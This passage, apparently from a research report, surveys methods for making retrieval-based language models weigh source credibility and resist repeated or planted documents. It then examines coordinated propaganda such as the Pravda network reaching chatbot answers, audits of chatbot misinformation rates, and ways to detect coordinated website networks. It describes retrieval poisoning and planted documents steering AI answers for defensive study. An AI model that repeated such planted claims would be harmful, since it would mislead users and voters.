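The simplest way to get models to act on source credibility is to ask them to. In their experiment with repeated tables, Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. The instruction strengthened the models' preference for a government agency over social media users. It helped more when one user's table appeared twice than when two users each had a table, which is sensible because a second user is at least a second source. In most cases,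 however, it did not restore the ranking the models had followed before the repetition.

A developer can also label each document with its credibility. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every real one. Labels that marked the fake articles as low in credibility raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8%, but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported similarly mixed results when models received four Wikipedia passages and one false article, each with a correct credibility score. The scores raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of quiz questions from 36.8% to 53.5%, but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 28.0% to 23.1%.

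These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may use labels better, but models still differ. In tests by Metales and colleagues, the note about reprints swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Llama 3.2. Zhu and colleagues found that instructions to verify sources only partly protected the research agents they tested.

### Training a model to disregard repetition

Since the instruction was not enough, Schuster and colleagues trained a model to answer as if each table had appeared only once. They used two copies of Gemma-3 4B. One, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, had a small set of added parameters that the training could adjust. Each training example had two versions, a prompt U with every table once and a prompt R with one table repeated. The student learned to minimize

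L = λ · D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant λ was 0.2, so the second term had four times the weight of the first.

The second term penalizes the student when repetition changes its answer. Suppose the teacher gives the archive's date a probability of 0.6 when no table is repeated. If repeating the blog's table lowers the student's probability for that date to 0.2, the divergence is 0.38. If the probability falls only to 0.5, the divergence is 0.02. The first term keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's. Without it, the student's other preferences could change as it learns to resist repetition. Schuster and colleagues ended the training with 200 steps on the first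 term alone.

The training used 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users, which the training had not included. In the test, the experimenters also told the student to consider the sources, so the results combine training with a prompt:

| Measure, in percentage points | Original model | Trained and prompted |
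|---|---|---|
| Preference for a government source over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the unsourced table is repeated | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for a government source over a social media user | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the user's table is repeated | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government source over no source. Its preference for government sources over social media nearly tripled from a low starting point, so the method also changed the model's original preferences.

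These results come from one small model and identical copies, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method would work in a more realistic system. The method also reduced the difference between the model's responses to two users with a table each and to two users named above a single table. That is right if the second user copied the first, but wrong if the two looked up the fact separately, and the prompts did not indicate which had happened.

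The student learns to match the answers of the teacher, which is the original model, whether or not they are correct. If the teacher prefers a government source that is wrong, the student learns to keep preferring it.

### Training a model to follow labels

Pan and colleagues aimed instead to make models respond to credibility labels at all, using a method they call credibility-aware generation. They collected about 15,000 training examples, each with a question and documents marked as high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels and led to the answer. They then trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to produce such explanations.

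The labels in the training data did not measure credibility in the usual sense. They came from a retriever's relevance scores, divided into three levels. What the models learned was to follow a label, and the tests then used labels with other meanings. For these, the researchers combined relevance R, source reliability S and the document's age T at the time of the question:

credibility = min{max[R − floor(T / threshold), 1], S}

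Levels run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and a document loses one level for each full period of age, whose length the threshold sets. This suits questions such as who holds an office today. For the Tarnholt bridge, the rule would give the lowest level to a newspaper report from the week of the opening, which might be the best evidence.

The results for Llama 2 7B show how much of the improvement came from the labels:

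| Condition | News with 75% fake articles | Time-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no labels | 17.9% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary training, no labels | 32.9% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary training, labels in the prompt | 38.3% | 58.9% |
| Training with labels and explanations | 44.2% | 82.6% |

On the fake news, more than half of the gain came from ordinary training on the same questions, and the final model still got most questions wrong. The full method made a much larger difference on the time-sensitive questions, where the wrong documents were outdated or irrelevant. But the ordinary training left out both the labels and the explanations, so the comparison does not show how much the labels contributed on their own.

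Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs new training for each model and depends on whoever assigns the labels at the time of the search. They also argue against simply discarding documents with a low label, because an imperfect label can remove useful text. Their trained 7B model did better than other models that received only the documents left after this filtering, but those models had not had the same training.

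### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

CrAM, the method of Deng and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters alone and intervenes while it processes the documents. If attention adds up over copies, as the simplified calculation for the bridge suggested, a system could counteract this by scaling the attention down. CrAM turns each document's credibility score s into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

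m = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In certain attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every token of the document by m and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. Text outside the documents, such as the question, has a multiplier of 1. With made-up scores for the bridge, and ignoring the rest of the prompt, a head that first divided its attention evenly would change like this:

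| Page | Score | Multiplier | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 9 | 1 | 25% | 55% |
| Website A | 6 | 0.5 | 25% | 27% |
| Website B | 5 | 0.33 | 25% | 18% |
| Website C | 3 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

The three websites' combined share falls from 75% to 45%. The lowest-scoring document always gets a multiplier of zero, even if its score is high. If website C had scored 8.7 and every other page between 8.7 and 9, those heads would still give it no weight.

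To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with a false document and the wrong answer it supported. They applied a multiplier of zero to the false document in one head at a time and recorded how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM changes the heads with the largest falls. Changing every head works less well. In Llama 3 8B, it cut accuracy on the quiz questions from 64.4% to 51.5%.

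| Llama 3 8B, quiz questions | Correct scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False article added, no defence | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents excluded | – | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

With only the four Wikipedia passages, the model had answered 64.3% correctly, so CrAM undid almost all of the damage. CrAM also did better than a 13B model that Pan and colleagues had trained. But when the credibility scores came from GPT-3.5, CrAM beat excluding low-scoring documents by only 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and two sets of questions. Exclusion also works with any model, while a developer who can only access a model through an ordinary API can't use CrAM.

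The false articles also helped CrAM on another set of questions, where Llama 3 8B scored 36.9% with CrAM and a false article, compared with 33.1% without the article. Deng and colleagues suspect that some articles revealed the correct answer by denying it, for example by claiming that Einstein, not Röntgen, had won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

A successor, *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removes the need for ready-made scores by estimating a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the others, on the theory that credible documents tend to be coherent with one another. It applies the estimate either by changing the model's attention or by a method that works without access to the model's internals. In the bridge case, this would probably make matters worse, because the copies agree with one another.

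### Credibility ratings in fact-checking

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most realistic test of credibility ratings. Its dataset, CONFACT, has 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages, as classified by GPT-4. For example, one page reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake. The ratings came from the volunteers who run Media Bias/Fact Check, so they weren't designed to match the right answers.

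Ge and colleagues tried using the ratings at three stages. They removed low-rated sources before ranking, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, or showed the model what was known about the source next to each passage. Because 486 of the claims were false, a system that always answered "No" would be right 79.5% of the time. The table therefore gives macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims. Always answering "No" would score about 44 on this measure.

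| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| None, step-by-step reasoning | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Low-rated sources removed | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Credibility added to relevance | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Shown to the model, direct answer | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Shown to the model, step-by-step reasoning | 68.3 | 73.9 |

Showing the model the ratings worked best, but the gains were small. For Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning without ratings did as well as reasoning with them. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point improvement in F1 for this model, but their table shows a rise over a direct answer of about two points with these ratings and three when a language model filled in the missing ones.

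Adding credibility to the ranking score made both models worse. The formula was

score = relevance + β · credibility

If a page's score is its relevance plus β times its credibility, and β = 0.5, an archive page about the town's churches with a relevance of 0.5 and a credibility of 0.9 scores 0.95. A page about the bridge from a poorly rated site, with a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.2, scores 0.90. It may lose its place to the archive page, which can't answer the question. Removing sources also has a drawback, because a fact-checker sometimes needs to see the misleading article to understand what it got wrong.

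### Background checks

A single score doesn't explain why a source deserves trust or on which subjects. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed instead giving models a short text on each source, covering details such as its owner, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. Part of the motivation was a popular chatbot that denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

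Giving GPT-4 a background check on a web page's publisher seemed to improve its answers. The model answered questions on disputed subjects from one page at a time, with and without the check. Eleven researchers in related fields compared the answers. In 220 judgements, they preferred the answer written with the check 165 times and the other 26 times, and had no preference 29 times. They also rated the answers written with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for those without. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were more often correct, and GPT-4 never had to choose between two pages.

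The checks also helped people. When the researchers answered questions from two conflicting pages, they found it easier to decide which to trust if each source had a check (1.95 on a 1-to-5 difficulty scale, compared with 2.88 without).

Writing the background checks was the weak point. Schlichtkrull compared generated checks with 1,000 from Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-3.5 recalled 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with Google, and contradicted about 6% in both cases. The scoring was imperfect, since the original checks scored only 84.1% against themselves, but the generated checks still missed most of the relevant facts. A more recent project, *MEDIAREF* (2026), is building a public collection of documents for background checks, with links to outside evidence that readers can inspect.

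### Debate between documents

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) assess documents separately, without information about their sources. Their system, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of a language model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a provisional conclusion with reasons. The agents then receive this conclusion and may revise their answers. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, up to a maximum of three rounds.

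Processing the documents separately allows an answer found in only one of them to be considered. In the bridge example, one agent would report 1911 without having processed the three pages that give 1921. But the aggregator would still receive three answers of 1921, with no sign that they came from one blog.

On a set of questions with subtly false documents, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 27.3% with all the documents in one prompt to 43.1% with the debate. GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.0% to 38.5%, though it had scored 31.0% with no documents. A harder set, RAMDocs, combined false documents with irrelevant ones and questions that had several right answers. The debate raised Llama 3.3's score on RAMDocs only from 32.6% to 34.4%. In another test, Wang and colleagues increased the number of false documents from one to three, and the debate's accuracy fell but stayed above that of the other methods.

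It also takes many more model runs. Ten documents and three rounds can take 33 runs instead of one. *Architecture Matters* (2026) uses this design to study planted documents, with one agent holding a false document and nine holding correct ones, so the majority is right. In the Tarnholt case, most of the pages are wrong if the archive is right.

### When the reputable source is wrong

Credibility labels do most harm when a trusted source is wrong and an obscure one is right. The tests by Pan and Deng and their colleagues were unlikely to show this, because their labels were designed to match the truth, so a model that followed them blindly would do very well. The news test gave fake articles low source ratings and real ones high ratings, and the main CrAM test scored Wikipedia passages 10 and false articles 1. When GPT-3.5 supplied the scores instead, CrAM's accuracy was 0.8 to 8.5 percentage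 points lower. With the real ratings in CONFACT, the best methods gained only a few points.

Judging claims only by the credibility of their sources can favour the wrong answer, as a hypothetical variation on the bridge example shows. Suppose the archive's page gives 1911 because a clerk misread a ledger, while a retired engineer's little-known blog gives 1912 and reproduces the builder's completion certificate. Assume that archives like this one are right 95% of the time, blogs like this one are right 60% of the time, and only the two dates are possible. Based on the sources alone, the odds in favour of 1911 are (0.95/0.05) / (0.6/0.4), or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If such a certificate is 50 times as likely to turn up when 1912 is the right date as when 1911 is, the odds fall to 12.7/50, and the probability of 1911 falls to 20%.

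A sensible system would start from the archive's reputation and let the certificate outweigh it. Several of the methods above make this difficult. A filter would remove the blog and the certificate with it. CrAM would give the blog no attention in the selected heads, because it is the lowest-scoring page. A model trained to follow labels might dismiss the blog because of its label, without weighing its contents. Debate does better, because the agent with the blog can cite the certificate. A background check might also help if it mentioned that the blogger had built bridges.

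It still isn't safe to believe every page with a certificate, since anyone who wants to mislead a model can invent one. When a page has a low credibility label, the useful response is to look for the original document, which a filter can't do, unlike a search agent.

### Who supplies the labels

Media Bias/Fact Check, which both Schlichtkrull and Ge and colleagues relied on, covers almost 7,000 outlets, which leaves out most of the web. It covered 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments with people, and nine of those entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information. A town archive or a bridge enthusiast's blog probably wouldn't have an entry. A system that treats a missing rating as a low one would penalize sources for being obscure.

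Ordinary readers are not a reliable substitute for credibility ratings. CONFACT's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. The ratings are also incomplete. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources, so a system that relied on its ratings would have had no warning about the rest.

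Automatic ratings cover more sources but add mistakes. When Ge and colleagues used a language model to fill gaps in the human ratings, they found no clear improvement over the human ratings alone.

Every rating also comes from a source with its own owners, funding and biases. Checking that source requires another rater, who also needs checking, and so on without end. Schlichtkrull accepts that a background check can only build on sources the reader already trusts. He suggests letting readers expand a check to see the evidence behind it, as far back as they want. This is a good reason to prefer a written check with links over a bare score, which gives readers nothing to dispute.

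### One answer, both answers or none

When documents disagree, a system should sometimes give more than one answer, depending on why they disagree. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one page may give 1963, for the basketball player, and another 1956, for a professor of the same name. Both are right, and Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it includes every valid date and no false one. When one valid answer had a single document and the number supporting the other rose from one to three, the score of a system that put all the documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%, because it tended to leave out the less common answer. Debate reduced this loss.

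The bridge opened only once, so at least one of its dates is wrong. If a correct date is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs c and no answer is worth 0, a system should commit to a date only if its probability p satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

For a pub quiz, c might be 1, so any date with a probability above 0.5 is worth giving. For an inscription on a monument, c might be 4, which raises the threshold to 0.8. A system that assigns 1911 a probability of 0.7 should give that date for the quiz but decline to give a single date for the inscription.

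Models do not seem to judge well by default when to abstain. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested seldom abstained even when the prompt allowed it, so allowing it does not guarantee that a model will abstain when it should. But a model that abstained whenever sources disagreed would be easy to sabotage, since anyone could block an answer by publishing a page that contradicts it.

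Presenting both dates is often more useful than abstaining, because the user then knows what to check. But a planted claim with no real support gains credibility if every answer mentions it as an alternative, and Wang and colleagues count including such a claim as an error. For the bridge, the system could report that the town archive gives 1911, and that several websites give 1921 but appear to have taken it from one blog, whose source nobody has checked. The system can give that answer only if it has kept the provenance record along with the dates. A filter or a single score would have discarded that record.

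## Coordinated misinformation in AI answers

The three Tarnholt websites copied a blog's date without meaning to mislead anyone. One person could deliberately produce the same search results by setting up three seemingly unrelated sites with the false date on each. The pages might look the same to a model, but a common operator may leave traces, such as a shared server, that unconnected copiers would not.

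### Coordination, concealment and falsehood

Coordinated misinformation requires outlets to act together, to hide this from readers and to spread a false claim. Each of these can occur without the others:

| Case | Coordinated | Concealed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency's clients publish its story | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Visitors to Tarnholt repeat the date on a misleading plaque | No | No | Yes |
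| One political network runs several sites that look like local newspapers | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Invented reporters place made-up stories in real newspapers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system can handle open coordination by counting the agency's story once, no matter how many outlets run it. The error on the plaque needs to be corrected. For the political network, readers mainly need to know who runs the sites.

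Chatbots rarely disclose that a site they cite is partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots. NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, conducted the audit and found that the chatbots cited partisan sites resembling local newspapers in 81 answers (48.2%). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. This finding concerns concealed partisanship and does not show that the answers were false.

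### The Pravda network

The best-known network in this debate is Pravda, a group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth". VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, counted at least 193 sites in the network in its report *Portal Kombat* (2024). The sites republished posts from pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and official bodies, largely by automated means, and produced no original reporting. Several sites aimed at different countries shared page code, external links and a server in Russia. VIGINUM later connected the network to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

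The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* links these articles to 207 false claims. The two figures can't be used to calculate how many articles repeat each claim, because an article that republishes an official statement may contain none of them.

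### Training data and live search

False claims can reach an AI answer through the model's training data or through pages that a search retrieves when a user asks a question. The training route is slow, and the pages have to get past the developer's filters and affect the model's parameters. To be retrieved, a page only has to rank well for one query.

Chatbots sometimes cite Pravda pages, which is direct evidence for the second route. Their repetition of new claims provides more. On 20 October 2026, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Within about a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot had repeated the accusation, which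 was too new to have come from training.

The accusation in the tools' answers may not have come entirely from retrieved pages. NewsGuard had asked the tools whether anyone had accused Talarico, so the question contained the accusation, and the pages that AI Overviews cited did not mention it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the tools cited fact-checkers when AFP repeated the test after those fact-checkers had debunked the video.

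Evidence for the training route is less direct. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom, and think government control of the media has influenced the models. But a state that controls most of the news in a language has far more influence over training data than one network of websites. Showing that Pravda articles changed a model through training would require comparing versions trained with and without them, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots can't do.

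It is also uncertain whether the network's operators intend to influence AI models. Axios reports NewsGuard's view that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes this purpose to many state-backed outlets. The network's enormous output fits this explanation, but would also suit an operator who wanted search traffic or had to show a sponsor results. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted AI models or benefited from them by accident. VIGINUM has documented how the Pravda sites work, but their purpose remains an inference from what they publish.

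In controlled experiments, such as those by Zhu and colleagues, planted documents changed the conclusions of research agents. Documents published by the Pravda operators could therefore have the same effect, whether or not anyone proves that the operators intended it.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. It may exist because the subject is obscure or because journalists haven't yet reported on a recent event.

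In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked whether data voids, rather than "grooming", could explain why chatbots cite Pravda pages. In grooming, propagandists flood the web so that models will learn or retrieve their claims. In April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five prompts came from an earlier NewsGuard report, five closely matched detailed Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers.

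Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 answers with Pravda links, only one explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make them look more credible than they are.

All 34 citations came from the ten narrow prompts. If citations had been equally common for every prompt, the three broad ones would have produced about eight. Alyukov and colleagues take this as support for the data-void explanation, because grooming should have affected answers on a wider range of subjects.

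The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. Suppose a network has published 40 pages on a topic, and a search returns ten pages on that topic at random. If there are also 200 reliable pages, an average of 1.7 results will come from the network. If there are only three reliable pages, the average will be 9.3. The scarcity of reliable pages explains the difference, but none of the results would come from the network if it had published nothing. Someone who deliberately publishes on neglected topics both exploits a data void and floods the search results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create some voids artificially.

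The narrow prompts also closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, which would help those pages rank highly even if reliable ones existed. To separate the effect of wording from the scarcity of reliable pages, researchers would need to test prompts on equally neglected topics with different wording. The experiment is also better evidence about retrieval than about training, since a citation shows only that the chatbot found the page. It tested whether grooming had worked, so its results don't rule out a failed attempt.

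A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also supports the importance of scarcity. According to NPR, it found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. This suggests that publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help, as would having chatbots tell users when they have found little good evidence. For the Tarnholt bridge, one well-sourced page by a local historian might prevent more false answers than blocking several websites.

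### Audits of chatbots on false claims

Audits of AI products have produced very different failure rates, partly because they asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that in August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses to questions about false claims then spreading in the news. NewsGuard asks these questions as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. It defends this mixture because all three kinds of user exist, but the 35% rate combines all three, so it is not the chance that a neutral question gets a false answer.

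According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot. All the published rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per chatbot. With so few questions, a chatbot whose true rate was 40% could easily score from 23% to 57%. The gap between Claude and Inflection is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the chatbots in the middle could easily be.

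NPR and NewsGuard ran a joint test in July 2026 and published the results in August. They chose 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions for each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR scored the answers.

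An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. An answer that met only some of the conditions was "muddled", which NPR counted as a failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

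The comparison with ordinary search used a more lenient standard. A chatbot failed only if it met none of the three conditions, and a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

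In most cases, AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage may lie in how they use what they find. In one answer, ChatGPT noted that the reported signature count for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Such tracing would help with the Tarnholt bridge. Claude's failed answers had more state-aligned sources than its successful ones, although this doesn't show that the sources caused the failures. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

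The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a less favourable analysis in the same month. It asked models about false claims and fake content circulating online, and several repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact had written about the subject. Publishing a correction can fill a data void, but it doesn't guarantee a model will find or use the correction.

### Later audits and elections

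Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* then tested how stable answers are by putting the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were generally correct, and the chatbots resisted well-established misinformation. But when asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Asking each question only once would miss this variation.

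Two autumn audits of AI answers about the US midterm elections found factual error rates that differ by a factor of almost eight. AFP reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers and either a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9%.

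Their methods could explain much of the gap, but it is hard to tell how much. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers. Longer answers also have more room for error. The second study covered 151,872 answers to questions from actual voters, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate.

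Most of these errors have nothing to do with coordinated misinformation. A wrong registration deadline, for example, can come from an old official page. The audits therefore measure how reliable chatbots are for voters, which depends only partly on how well they resist propaganda.

| Audit | Questions | Products | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts about claims from the Pravda network | 4 chatbots | Supports the false claim | 5% |
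| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, including leading and malicious prompts | 10 chatbots | Repeats the false claim | 35% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions about state-backed narratives | 6 chatbots | Falls short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in NPR, October 2026 | Questions from voters | 7 AI products | Has a clear factual error | 5.1% |
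| Forum AI, in AFP, autumn 2026 | Questions about elections | 8 models | Has at least one factual error | Almost 40% |

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The rates in the table can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the questions, products and scoring all changed. Even NewsGuard's own series is difficult to interpret. It reported that false claims had almost doubled in a year, but chatbots had also stopped declining to answer:

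| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

False answers and debunks both became more common. Among responses that gave an answer, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the headline figure.

NewsGuard has also used the term "fail rate" in two ways. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) defines it as the share of responses that either repeat a false claim or give no answer. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. But a NewsGuard press release (2025) announced that the average fail rate had doubled, which is roughly true only of the share of responses that repeat false claims. Which measure is better depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure, though a refusal is safer than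 a false answer for someone who might believe it.

The fail rate also changed from month to month, from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard suggested that the rate fell in July because there were fewer breaking stories and so fewer data voids. It also suspected that chatbots were treating frequent repetition as a sign of consensus. This fits the experiments on repetition, but the audits did not test it by varying how often a claim appeared.

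The reported rate can also depend on how responses are scored. In NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, as summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 of 570 responses contained the false narrative and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The rate is 27% counting only the first group and 32% counting both, and NewsGuard published the higher figure. Results also vary by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English.

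A better design would test many new claims each month, each the same number of days after it first appeared, using the same kinds of prompts and the same scoring throughout. Repeating the same questions wouldn't solve the problem, because a false claim becomes easier to debunk once fact-checkers have written about it.

NewsGuard's findings also call for care because it sells reliability ratings for news sites, and so benefits if people conclude that chatbots choose their sources badly. Alyukov and colleagues also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all the prompts or the scoring rules for its March 2025 report, which gave a rate of 33% for Pravda claims. NewsGuard's response to such criticism is that it gives researchers prompts on request, and that later tests differ because the chatbots and the web have changed. Its commercial interest does not make its findings wrong. The chatbots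 did fairly well in its joint test with NPR, which had no ratings to sell, although NewsGuard had supplied the narratives and the fact-checks.

### Detecting a network

Detecting coordination means finding sites that have more in common than chance would explain. Investigators look for shared text, near-simultaneous publication, links to the same obscure pages, a common server and a common owner. Most of the methods come from research on social media accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general approach that links two accounts if they behave in suspiciously similar ways, removes the weak links and examines the groups that remain.

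The same approach can work for websites. A rare feature in common is better evidence than an ordinary one, so a simple weight for the link between sites A and B is

w(A, B) = Σ ln(N / n)

The sum runs over the features that the two sites share, N is the number of sites in the collection, and n is the number of sites with that feature. Like IDF in keyword search, the formula rewards rarity. Suppose two of the Tarnholt websites belong to a collection of 10,000 sites and share three features:

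| Shared feature | Sites with the feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Server address | 40 | 5.5 |
| Advertising account | 3 | 8.1 |

Sites that share a server address normally share a hosting company, so adding all three weights would count one fact twice. Without the first weight, the total is 13.6. If the third site uses the same advertising account, all three sites form a group. A shared account is strong evidence because the advertising income from all three sites goes to the same place. A shared server address is weaker evidence because a cheap hosting service may put many unrelated customers on one machine.

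Two websites can publish the same stories without coordinating, so their overlap has to be compared with what would be expected by chance. Suppose 2,000 local stories were available in a year, and website A published 50 of them and website B 40. If both had chosen at random, they would share about 50 × 40 / 2,000 = 1 story, and the probability of sharing 12 would be less than one in a billion. But sites don't choose at random. If ten stories were important enough that both sites were bound to cover them, the expected overlap would be 10.6, and the probability of sharing 12 or more would be about 12%. Whether 12 shared stories suggest coordination therefore depends on how many stories both sites are assumed to have covered because of their importance.

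A more careful test repeatedly reassigns stories to sites at random, keeping the number of stories per site and the number of sites per story the same. It then counts how often the shuffled sites overlap as much as the real ones. This accounts for many sites covering the biggest stories. The threshold must also be strict, because a large collection has many pairs. The 6,877 outlets in the study of copied news by Metales and colleagues form about 23.6 million pairs, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 236,000 of them by chance.

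Timing helps distinguish copying from coincidence. If two sites publish the same story at random times on the same day, there is only a 1.4% chance that they publish it within ten minutes of each other. If they did so for eight of the 12 shared stories, coincidence would be a very unlikely explanation. The pattern could still be innocent, because newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency may publish its stories automatically as they arrive.

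Syndicated news is the main source of false positives. Most of the matching articles that Metales and colleagues labelled had innocent explanations, so a detector that relied on text and timing would mostly flag ordinary newspapers. Checking for an agency credit or a named owner would clear many of them, since these outlets don't hide the connection. A statistical test can show that sites are connected, but not whether they conceal the connection or whether their claims are false.

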